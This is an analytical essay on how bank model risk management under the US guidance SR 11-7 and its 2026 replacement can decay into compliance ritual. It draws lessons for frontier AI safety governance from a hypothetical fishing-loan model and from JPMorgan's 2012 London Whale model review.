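# AI safety governance and the risk of compliance ritual: lessons from bank model risk management

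## Bank model risk management, AI safety governance and how to recognise a compliance ritual

Model risk management is a bank's work to find and limit the harm that wrong or misused quantitative models can do. In the United States it took its modern form when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). This guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, told banks how they should test, document and review the models they rely on. The Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). AI safety governance is much younger. It consists of the policies, tests and reviews that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) use to try to keep their models from causing serious harm, together with the laws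 and outside checks that others are adding.

In both bank model risk management and AI safety governance, specialists build a system whose behaviour they can only partly predict, other people examine it, and a written judgement goes to whoever decides on its use. The weak point is the use of that judgement, because a bank can review a model, file the report and carry on exactly as it would have done without one. Practitioners know this criticism. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), who draw on more than a decade of this work in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, still feel the need to say that checking models is "not merely a regulatory checkbox". The same doubt applies to AI, because oversight of frontier developers so far consists largely of documents that the developers write themselves. Those documents are a reasonable start if they change decisions, but otherwise they may do some damage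 by giving outsiders a reason to believe that somebody has checked.

### Bank models and the people who check them

A bank model applies statistical or economic theory to data to produce an estimate. Credit scoring models, a familiar kind, rank loan applicants by how likely they are to default. Other models estimate an amount that a day's trading losses should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. Banks also use models to value securities, set reserves and spot fraud.

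A model can mislead a bank because it contains an error or, even if it is sound, because the bank uses it in conditions it doesn't fit. Toronto Centre's *Supervision of Bank Model Risk Management* (2021), a guide by the former examiner John O'Keefe, gives an example of the second problem. US mortgage lenders once capped most loans at 90 to 95 percent of a property's value and made borrowers buy insurance until they owned at least a tenth of the home. Lenders dropped those requirements in the 2000s, but the banks' default models still relied on the experience of the 1990s, so they underestimated what falling house prices would do to loan losses. The models that set the banks' capital had the same flaw, and many banks went into the crisis with too little capital.

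Inside a bank, developers build and document the model, and a business manager, known as the model's owner, accepts responsibility for it. Validators then check whether it works as intended. They should have had no part in building it and no stake in the outcome, and they typically report to someone senior such as the chief risk officer. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether developers and validators followed the bank's policies. Bank supervisors expect validators to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed.

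Bank examiners work for the government and do not re-check every model. According to Toronto Centre, they review the important ones in rotation, asking what each is for and how much depends on it, reading the development file and the validation report, and talking to the validators. If they find a serious fault, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank is expected to fix.

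### A small model of fishing loans

Toronto Centre describes a hypothetical bank that has spent three years lending to fisheries for boats, repairs and fish farms. It has made about 200 loans, and nine have defaulted. The bank wants to estimate each borrower's chance of default and use the estimates as inputs to other models of loan losses and reserves.

With so few defaults to learn from, the bank asks its loan officers which features of a borrower or a loan matter, and has them assign a default probability to every existing loan. It then fits a logit regression, a standard formula for turning such features into a probability:

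log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the features, p is the probability of default, and the fitting procedure picks the weights b that best match the data. Normally the data record whether each loan defaulted. Here they record what the loan officers thought, so the regression can only reproduce the officers' opinions. Even a very good fit would show only that the officers were consistent, not that they were right.

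Validators ought to catch this. Under the guide, they should not rely on the documentation alone but should independently replicate some of the input data and estimates and try other approaches before they approve or reject the model's use. In the example, a supervisor raises the problem, objecting that the variable the model predicts "is an expert opinion and not a fact". The bank lacks the data for a statistical model, but it may treat the officers' estimates as an openly qualitative method if it documents how they arrived at them and validators review that method. Meanwhile, it should look for default data from other banks and collect its own.

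After approving a credit model, a bank can monitor it by sorting borrowers into ten groups by risk score and tracking each group's default rate over the first three months of the loan, the next three, and so on. Default rates should rise with the risk score. If they do not, the bank reviews the model, then updates it, then replaces it. With the fishing loans, a bank could run this check every quarter for years and learn almost nothing, because there are only nine defaults across ten groups of 20 loans, an average of fewer than one per group. Even the overall default rate of 4.5 percent is imprecise, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 percent.

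### What a frontier AI developer produces

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that might help an attacker break into computer networks. The developer probably already has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework's main readers are the staff who must follow it and the outsiders who want to hold the company to it. Staff, sometimes with outside specialists, run capability tests, such as having the model attack a practice network. The results go first to the people in the company who decide whether to release the model. The developer releases the model with a system card, a report for customers, researchers, journalists and officials on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

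Some developers write more than this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is mainly for the person who decides whether to approve that use. A risk report periodically assesses the risks a developer's models pose and explains why the developer judges them acceptable. Executives and directors read it, and so can the public if the company releases it. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer check its claims or conduct, and the terms of the engagement determine who sees the result.

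A system card is closer to a bank's development file than to a validation report, since the developer is describing its own model. Checking roles are also less developed at AI developers than at banks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers, and seven get 0 percent for the involvement of internal audit. The median score for risk governance is 20 percent, against 75 percent that the industry has shown to be achievable. The scores cover only what a framework contains, so a developer could score well with a framework that nobody follows, or badly despite good unwritten habits.

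AI safety governance also has no settled counterpart to the bank examiner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, outside assessment of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remains limited. Most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and standardised external audits do not exist.

### Compliance ritual, and four questions that detect it

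A compliance ritual is oversight that people carry out and record but whose findings do not change what the organisation does. The idea predates current practice in both fields. Sociologists have long described how following a rule can turn from a means into the goal itself, and Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society* is subtitled *Rituals of Verification*. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, cites Power's book.

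A compliance ritual can be expensive, and skilled people can carry it out well and in good faith. It is a ritual if the organisation would have done the same thing without it, which is hard to observe. Approval rates are weak evidence either way. Toronto Centre reports that validators in most instances recommend a model for use while asking its developers to address particular concerns. Perhaps those validators have little power, or perhaps developers who expect a hard review fix the faults beforehand, in which case the review has had its effect before anyone writes the report. Sudjianto and Zhang want some of the checking to happen during development, so that problems surface before the bank fully deploys the model. An outsider who sees only the final approval can't tell whether the validators were weak or the developers had already fixed the faults.

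Four questions get closer, and they work as well for a safety case as for a validation report.

1. Could the review have come out negative? There has to be some result that would count as failure, preferably fixed before the work begins, and a reviewer who is free to report it. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that a bank should reject a model whose deficiencies are too severe to address within its framework. AI safety frameworks are weaker here. They typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and all twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* score below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate. A reviewer in that position can record a worry but will struggle to record a fail.
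2. Did someone with power act on a negative finding? Acting might mean rejecting the model, restricting it, delaying it or rebuilding it. A plan to fix the problem later should count only once somebody has carried it out. As evidence that validators have influence, the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed to "a pattern of actual instances" in which their work had changed a model or its use. That is harder to fake than a reporting line.
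3. Was the judgement later compared with what happened? On the fishing loans this means waiting to see whether the borrowers with high risk scores default more often. Pleasant results are not enough, since, as the Federal Reserve and OCC warned, people who use a model may think its risk is low simply because their decisions appear to have turned out well. The comparison needs a prediction specific enough to be wrong.
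4. Did effort go where harm could be greatest? Toronto Centre illustrates one way to decide, a grid that rates models from 1 to 10 by complexity and financial impact. On it a simple model with high impact rates 6 and a highly complex one with moderate impact rates 5. Validators then use the rating to set how often they re-check a model. A bank that gives every model the same exhaustive review probably has too little time for the few that could sink it.

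A single "no" is weak evidence of a compliance ritual, because a new model has no outcomes to compare yet and a sound one may give reviewers no reason for a negative finding. Answers that remain "no" through many reviews and several years are stronger evidence.

### Why documents are necessary and prove little

Good documentation alone doesn't justify a "yes" to any of these questions. The fishing bank could have a complete file, with a statement of purpose, regression output, a validation report and quarterly charts, even if the review was always going to approve the model, or if everyone noted a fault and nobody fixed it. It could also have that file if no one ever checked the forecasts, or if staff spent weeks on 200 loans while the mortgage model waited. Completeness is also easy to aim for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from auditing in other industries, warns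 that audit criteria and documentation can decay into box-ticking that companies learn to game. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. As a remedy, the paper proposes combining standard evidence requirements with professional judgement about risk.

But a "yes" to any of these questions depends on a record. We can show that a review could have failed only if someone wrote down what would count as failure before the tests began. To show that a manager acted, we need dated records of the finding and the response. Forecasts must be recorded before we can compare them fairly with events, because people remember their forecasts as better than they were. To judge where the effort went, we need a list of the models and the work done on each.

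Reviewers need the record even sooner, since they can't challenge what nobody has written down. One line in the fishing model's file reveals its flaw by explaining that loan officers supplied the default probabilities. Any competent reader who sees that line can object. If it were missing, the file would show a regression on default probabilities with a good fit, and a reviewer would have to go back to the underlying loan data to find the problem. The Federal Reserve and OCC accordingly asked in 2011 for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates, its limits and its key assumptions, and they held that model risk management would be ineffective without it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 (SR 26-2) states more mildly that adequate documentation "helps to support" the work.

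US supervisors have moved the same way in their general instructions. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026), the heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division, told examiners not to give excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation that pose no material risk to a bank. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced a rule with similar priorities. This is a sensible answer to ritual because it directs effort towards what could harm a bank. But it is hard to know in advance which gaps in a record are harmless. At the fishing bank, a missing note on the source of the default probabilities would look like a clerical slip to any examiner who did not already know the source.

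## The US guidance on bank models, from 2011 to its replacement in 2026

US supervisors had written about bank models before 2011, but mostly about how to validate them. SR 11-7 expanded the guidance to cover how banks build models, what they use them for and who is responsible for them. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the five-page cover letter to examiners, applied the guidance to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for each bank's size and reliance on models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

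### What supervisors asked for in 2011

The central demand was effective challenge, which in the Federal Reserve's words depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". The mortgage models of the 2000s, for example, still relied on default data from the 1990s after lenders had loosened their terms. A validator needs competence to see that the old data no longer describe the new loans. She needs incentives to say so, which for the Federal Reserve and OCC meant separation from the developers, backed by sensible pay and a supportive culture. She also needs enough influence to get the model changed when the head of mortgage lending objects.

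Validation had three core elements, and each could have caught the mortgage problem at a different time. A review of conceptual soundness examines the design, data and judgement behind a model, so a good reviewer would have asked at the outset whether the 1990s were a fair guide. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model out of date, and could have detected the looser terms as lenders introduced them. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Its findings are the hardest to dispute, but it would have revealed the problem only after borrowers began to default.

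If results fell consistently outside limits the bank had set in advance, the Federal Reserve expected the bank to adjust or rebuild the model. For some models, like the one for the fishing loans, banks have too little data for a proper test. In those cases, the Federal Reserve expected senior managers to know the model's limitations and compensate for them, for instance by restricting its use or also relying on other methods.

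In the letter, the Federal Reserve also told banks to consider materiality, so a bank whose decisions depended heavily on models needed a more rigorous system than one that barely used them. But it said every bank should review each model at least once a year to see whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough. It also asked banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, and to write documentation that an outsider could follow.

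The 2011 guidance already included outcome testing, proportionality and reviewers with power, which people now recommend as remedies for box-ticking. If oversight at many banks became routine anyway, the cause was not that the guidance left these out.

### How the guidance could harden into routine

The slide into ritual probably began with the definition of a model. The 2011 guidance defined a model as any quantitative method that applied theories, techniques or assumptions to turn data into estimates, including methods whose inputs were entirely expert opinion. That covers a trading desk's pricing engine and arguably a branch manager's spreadsheet. Bank Director's *Move Your Model Risk Management From Policy to Practice* (2016) reported that most banks were still struggling to decide what counted as a model. A bank in doubt is safer including the item, because an examiner may object to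 a missing model, while an unnecessary one takes up only staff time.

Every model on the list then needs a review at least once a year. Suppose a bank has 600 models and 20 validators, who together have 4,400 working days a year (the numbers are invented). If each yearly review takes five days, reviews take up 3,000 days, which leaves 1,400 days for 35 full validations of 40 days each. Even if the bank reserves those for its 200 most important models, each model gets a full validation only once in nearly six years. If the bank stops reviewing the other 400 models every year, reviews take 1,000 days and the validators can complete 85 full validations a year, enough to cover all 200 important models in less than two and a half years. In the first case, the validators work diligently and honestly all year but have little time for the models that matter.

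Banks also did more than the guidance recommended. The Federal Reserve wanted a yearly review to check whether more work was necessary, while the guidance recommended full validation only at "some fixed interval". In *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for banks with up to $30 billion in assets, the OCC acknowledged that this interval had come to mean a year, and that even small, simple banks were carrying out full validations annually or setting up in-house modelling teams, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC didn't say who had misread the guidance, but it promised to repeat the correct reading to its own examiners, which suggests that some of them had misread it too.

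An examiner can establish in minutes that a validation report is missing or out of date, and the bank can hardly dispute it. To show that a report's reasoning is weak, the examiner has to understand the model about as well as the validator did, and then win an argument with specialists who know the bank better. Findings about missing documents are therefore easier to make and defend. Banks notice which findings come up and put their effort there, and validators start to write for the examiner instead of the person who uses the model.

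This last step is an inference from incentives, and there is less evidence for it than for the others. Comparing how many examiners' findings concern missing paperwork and how many concern faulty models would test it. Banks and supervisors keep those findings confidential, so outsiders have to rely mostly on complaints from people with an interest in the answer.

### What the Government Accountability Office decided

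In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and gives Congress legal opinions, whether the SR 11-7 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and the Federal Reserve had not sent SR 11-7.

The Federal Reserve replied that its supervisory letters are not binding and only make its views transparent. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that SR 11-7 was nevertheless a rule for the purposes of the Act. The Act's legislative history shows that Congress meant it to cover guidelines and policy statements too, and the guidance told all banks what their internal policies should look like. GAO also considered an exception for procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders, but rejected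 it because the actions listed in SR 11-7 "could lead to and encourage change" in how banks run themselves. SR 11-7 stayed in use for another six and a half years.

Critics of the guidance can fairly cite GAO's decision to show that "non-binding" was a poor description of the guidance's practical weight, but not as evidence of how examiners applied it. GAO found that SR 11-7 was likely to have a "substantial impact" based on its wording, earlier GAO opinions and a court case about the valuation of natural gas. It asked the Federal Reserve's lawyers for their view but took no evidence on how often examiners faulted banks for departing from the guidance, or which departures they faulted.

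### The critics and their interests

In *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, one banker complained that "there is a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance". The banker said that people were producing many reports while the management of model risk had got worse. By this account, the paperwork had not only wasted effort but also crowded out the work of managing model risk.

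In October 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large, regional and foreign banks in the United States, told the White House's science office that the 2011 guidance had delayed the approval of new or updated AI tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). That figure is a maximum rather than an average, and it concerns generative and adaptive AI, which hardly existed in banks when supervisors wrote the guidance. It also doesn't separate delays caused by useful review, such as holding up a tool because nobody can explain its errors, from delays that may be ritual, such as holding one up because a template has an empty section.

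The Institute's members and the banker's employer would save money under lighter rules. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, wrote in 2026 that the guidance was widely seen as overly prescriptive yet unclear in key areas, but its clients are largely the same companies. The OCC's 2025 bulletin is stronger evidence, because in it a supervisor conceded that its own guidance had led to work done without regard to risk. But the OCC's stated aim in the bulletin was to reduce regulatory burden, so it was not neutral either.

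Many of the people who check the models are on the other side. *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, a Risk.net article on SR 11-7's replacement, reported that model risk managers wanted to save SR 11-7 while one of the largest industry groups lobbied to get rid of it. The managers also have an interest, since the guidance supports their jobs. But their support is compatible with the complaint about paperwork, since a validator can think that half of the yearly reviews are pointless and still want the guidance because the business side listens to validators during the other half because of it.

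This evidence makes a fairly strong case that banks spent effort on models that did not warrant it. The banker also claimed that the quality of risk management declined, but there is little evidence for this except assertions by people who were well placed to know and had something to gain.

### What changed in April 2026

In the 2011 guidance, supervisors wrote throughout about what banks "should" do. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote its 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, jointly with the FDIC this time. They used "should" only once, in a footnote about generative and agentic AI, which the guidance does not cover. Elsewhere they describe what "sound practice" involves.

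| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, with allowance for size and complexity | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates by means of theory, techniques or assumptions | Only "complex" methods, without simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Materiality | An important consideration | Exposure and purpose together |
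| Review | Each model at least once a year | No fixed cycle |
| Quality of validation | Critical review by objective, knowledgeable people, and action on what they find | Rigour and effectiveness, whatever the organisational structure |
| Departure from the guidance | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

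Several of these changes address the problems described above. The new definition should shorten inventories, and dropping the yearly minimum for reviews gives validators more time for the models that matter. The $30 billion threshold excludes most small banks, although the agencies kept an exception for those with unusually complex or widespread models. Supervisors also accept that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before it has been validated, provided the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limits and adds controls, such as a cap on its use.

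A drawback of the narrower definition is that it excludes spreadsheets that do simple arithmetic, however much money depends on them, because the agencies based it on complexity rather than consequence. A bank's ordinary controls still apply to such tools, but the part of its system that provides effective challenge does not.

The clause on validation is harder to judge. It is plainly aimed at banks that moved their validators to a separate unit on the organisation chart and thought that solved the problem. The 2026 guidance keeps the definition of effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. But according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it drops the supporting detail on reporting lines, pay, the authority to challenge developers and the specific tasks of internal audit. Those were imperfect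 signs of independence, but an examiner could check them. Supervisors really want rigour, which is much harder to observe from outside. The change may therefore make examination depend more on judgement where judgement was already difficult.

Under SR 26-2, a bank will also not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance. But in a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. How useful that power is depends on what examiners may now treat as unsafe, which is part of a wider dispute about their findings.

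### How banks match the depth of review to the risk

The 2026 text is most specific about materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and the bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or to manage its financial risks. The bank considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions. If the bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may limit its work to identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material.

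Many banks already sorted their models into tiers in roughly this way. In *One inventory, one lifecycle*, Moody's describes a survey with Risk.net in which 67 percent of investment banks, 58 percent of retail banks and 52 percent of commercial banks called their model governance mature. Mature meant having a central inventory, defined tiers, independent validation and oversight. The banks were rating themselves, and Moody's sells services to them. Banks still complain in Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* that they spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. The survey results make it hard to blame these reviews simply on a lack of tiers.

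The yearly floor is one explanation. Another is that whoever moves a model into the lowest tier gets little credit if nothing happens and a good deal of blame if the model later fails. But a model's owner may want a low rating to avoid the work. The reliability of a tier therefore depends on the independence of the person who assigns it, so proportionality cannot replace effective challenge.

McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that some banks are moving from periodic validation of lower-tier models to validation after a trigger. A trigger might be a change in the model, a new use for it or a drop in its accuracy. This uses validators' time better than a fixed schedule does, as long as somebody watches for triggers and the data are good enough to show them.

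The fishing loans show how that condition can fail. The bank in the example is presumably too small for the new guidance, but suppose a large bank had the same portfolio. Two hundred loans are a small exposure, though the model's purpose is more serious because its estimates feed into models of losses and reserves. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the model is material. If the bank calls it immaterial, the bank can skip the conceptual review and only monitor performance. It would learn almost nothing from monitoring nine defaults, whereas the conceptual review would have revealed that the data were loan officers' opinions.

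The bank may still be making the right choice, because even a badly wrong model of 200 loans can't do much damage. Proportionality means accepting some errors of this kind to find larger ones elsewhere. A low rating becomes dangerous if the portfolio grows and nobody revisits it, so the agencies ask banks to watch for conditions that would make a model material. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a model that treats customers badly without costing the bank much could rank low.

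### Does the lighter text restore substance or remove force?

Supporters of the change think validators will now do less but better work. Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'* reports that banks welcomed the chance to decide which reviews come first, although one model risk executive said nobody knew what to do. *More Flexibility, More Judgment in Model Risk*, published by the industry body ProSight, says the new text is less prescriptive but does not lower expectations. KDOA (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on complying with the guidance, similarly says that proportionality "removes the cover of a checklist". A bank can no longer defend a poor review by pointing to a complete file, and has to explain why it chose each control.

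The compliance writers Matt Kelly and Tom Fox, on the Compliance Podcast Network, argue that the new text leaves decisions about materiality and oversight to management, and that compliance staff and internal auditors lose leverage to insist on prudent controls. They worry particularly about models that detect money laundering, because the law in that area is strict and the guidance is now vague. They exaggerate how much the guidance was shortened when they compare 109 pages with 12, since the 2011 guidance had only about 21. The 109-page figure is probably for the OCC's handbook for examiners, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew on the same day. That withdrawal matters too, because examiners use a handbook to know what to look for.

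The disagreement is largely about where a reviewer's influence comes from. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to restrict a profitable mortgage model could tell the head of lending that the examiners would object. Now she has to argue that the model is likely to lose the bank money. She will probably lose that argument if her concern is a missing form, and the bank will be no worse off. But a well-run bank will listen if she has found that the model relies on data from the wrong decade, because she then has a good case on the merits.

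The optimistic reading is therefore most likely to hold at the banks that least need supervision. In a boom, a model that underestimates losses looks fine and makes money, and the head of lending can point to years of good results. In 2011, the Federal Reserve called validation an important check in benign conditions because estimates of loss can then become too optimistic. Validators most need outside support at such times, but the remaining threat of action against unsafe practices is then at its weakest because nothing has gone wrong yet.

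SR 26-2 seems to direct effort better than the earlier guidance but put less power behind it. It is too early to know which effect is larger. Outcome testing survives mostly intact. *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*, another Risk.net survey, found that the rewrite had a mixed reception and that most banks expected US supervisors to look less closely at model risk. This shows only what banks expect, but their expectations matter because a reviewer's leverage depends partly on what colleagues think an examiner will do.

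Most of the banks in that survey expected European supervisors to become stricter. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, finalized its own expectations, SS1/23, in May 2023. They took effect on 17 May 2024. Treliant's *Supervisory Expectations on Model Risk Management* lists the accountability of senior managers and the use of AI among the areas with far-reaching changes. According to Moody's, SS1/23 extended model risk management to a wider set of decision tools and to AI components inside a bank's processes. The same tool at an international bank can therefore count as a model in London but not in New York. The British approach closes gaps that the American one leaves open, but it also encourages the long inventories that helped to exhaust American validators.

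### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning stays within the guidance. The Bank Policy Institute had argued for a narrower scope. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its paper with the Institute of International Bankers, repeats its objection that traditional validation does not suit models whose output can vary from one run to the next. The objection has some merit, since outcomes analysis is straightforward for a model that predicts a default rate but much harder for an assistant that drafts a different letter each time. The trade groups suggest that banks rely more on reviewing outcomes, continuous monitoring and controls on each use.

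Despite the exclusion, banks are still subject to oversight and remain responsible for suitable controls. Examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools. In April the agencies promised a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the two trade groups still described it as planned on 22 July, and it apparently had not appeared by late November. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

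On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework for examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework has 16 components, including testing, documentation and independent challenge, and groups uses of AI into four illustrative tiers by the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff to draft documents.

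This is a better way to rank systems than the boundary in SR 26-2, which excludes simple rules no matter how much harm they could do. The OCC also says that the framework creates no new requirements and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. But the OCC had intended the 2011 guidance as a set of principles too, and whether the framework stays optional depends on what examiners ask for and what banks conclude from their questions.

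## JPMorgan in 2012: a review that found faults and approved the model

Nine months after the 2011 guidance came out, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, approved a new risk model for a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion that year. Banks normally keep their model reviews confidential, but after a loss this large, investigators published internal emails that let outsiders follow this one almost day by day.

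Most of the detail comes from two reports. A task force of JPMorgan managers published a 129-page review in January 2013, and in March the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released the 300-page *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Neither group was impartial. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the bank's report an inside job because its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the one Dimon had already reached about himself. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, had campaigned for limits on banks' trading. But the task force admitted many embarrassing things about the bank's model review, and the two reports agree on the main facts.

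### A breached limit and a new model

The traders worked in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, whose job was to manage the bank's excess cash while minimising risk, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*. The office had bought credit derivatives as a hedge, but its positions grew so large that people in the market nicknamed one of its traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

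One of the office's limits was on value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A portfolio with a one-day value-at-risk of $100 million at the 95 percent level should lose more than $100 million on about one day in twenty, but the figure does not measure how much more.

In mid-January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Instead of cutting the office's positions, managers told Dimon that an improved model was nearly ready, and he approved raising the bank-wide limit to $140 million until 31 January. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) confirms that the bank raised the limit because it expected value-at-risk to fall. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January, and the bank applied it retroactively from 27 January. According to the subcommittee, this cut the office's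 value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. The positions were the same, so the reduction came from the formula.

The traders kept buying after the breach ended. The subcommittee found that the face value of the contracts rose from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of roughly $2 billion since the start of the quarter. It also returned to the old model, which raised the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The loss had reached $6.2 billion by the end of December, according to the consultant Dolfing (2024).

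### What the reviewers knew

The office had developed the model itself. Its traders thought the old one overstated their risk, and the developer reported to one of the traders who wanted it replaced. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, citing the task force's findings, reports that he asked for more support and did not get it. The office had also considered a model from JPMorgan's investment bank but rejected it.

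The Model Review Group was separate from the office, and it noticed faults in the model. The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next. The reviewers called this process "error prone" and wrote that it would not scale. They approved the model anyway, with an action plan for the office to automate the calculation. The task force concluded that the reviewers had no good reason to think the office could do this on schedule, and that nobody checked whether it had.

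The reviewers also required only limited backtesting (checking how often actual losses exceeded the forecast), and the task force thought they paid too little attention to the results they received. The office said it lacked the data for a longer test. According to Dolfing, the reviewers also didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's. That comparison matters because if two models' results for the same portfolio differ by a factor of two, at least one model is badly wrong, and a reviewer needs a reason to believe it is the old one before approving the new one.

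Part of the answer turned out to be an arithmetic mistake. To measure how volatile a rate was, the developer meant to divide each change in the rate by the average of its old and new values. The spreadsheet divided by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

Suppose a rate moves from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The intended formula gives a change of 9.5 percent, and the one actually used gives 4.8 percent. The mistake halves every movement, so the market looks half as volatile and value-at-risk comes out lower. The task force could not establish when the mistake entered the spreadsheet, so it would be unfair to blame the reviewers for missing it. But they had identified the conditions in which someone was likely to make such a mistake without anyone noticing.

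Staff in the office also urged the reviewers to hurry while the office was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The temporary limit expired the day after the approval.

### The measure that the office's risk staff dismissed

JPMorgan also had a second measure of the portfolio's risk, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which regulators were introducing to help decide how much capital banks should hold against positions like these. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in extremely bad conditions, while value-at-risk covers an ordinary bad day. According to the subcommittee, the estimated loss rose quickly in January and reached $6.3 billion in late February.

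A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage" because they were two or three times what the office had seen before. He suspected an error in the calculation, but the portfolio had been growing for weeks.

The $6.3 billion figure was an estimate of the loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year in a thousand, not a forecast for any particular year. Levin therefore claimed too much when he described the projection as accurate, even though the final loss was $6.2 billion. If anything, losing nearly that much within the year suggests that the measure was too low. The figure was still a good reason to look at the positions again.

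The manager's doubts were also reasonable, because the measure was new and new risk calculations are often wrong, as the spreadsheet shows. But the difference in how the office treated good and bad results is hard to defend. In January a change of formula halved one measure of risk, and the office readily accepted the result. A few weeks later another measure more than doubled, and the office's risk staff assumed that somebody had miscalculated. If the office had doubted both numbers equally, it would have had to find out why they were moving in opposite directions, and the growth in the portfolio was the obvious place to start.

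### Was the review a ritual?

The review could formally have ended in rejection, but the bank had already planned around approval, since Dimon had raised the limit on the understanding that a lower number was coming. The reviewers also seem to have had no result in mind that would have counted as failure. Nobody had settled beforehand how error-prone a process could be before they should reject it, so they were able to record a serious fault and approve the model in the same document.

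Nobody with power acted on what the reviewers found. The bank abandoned the model in May because of the losses, not because of the review. An action plan can be a sensible compromise when a model is basically sound, as long as the bank restricts the model's use until the work is finished. Here the office got the full benefit of the lower number on the first day, before it had made the repairs, so it had little reason to make them. If the reviewers had kept using the old figure for the limit until the automation was complete, the traders would have had a strong reason to finish it.

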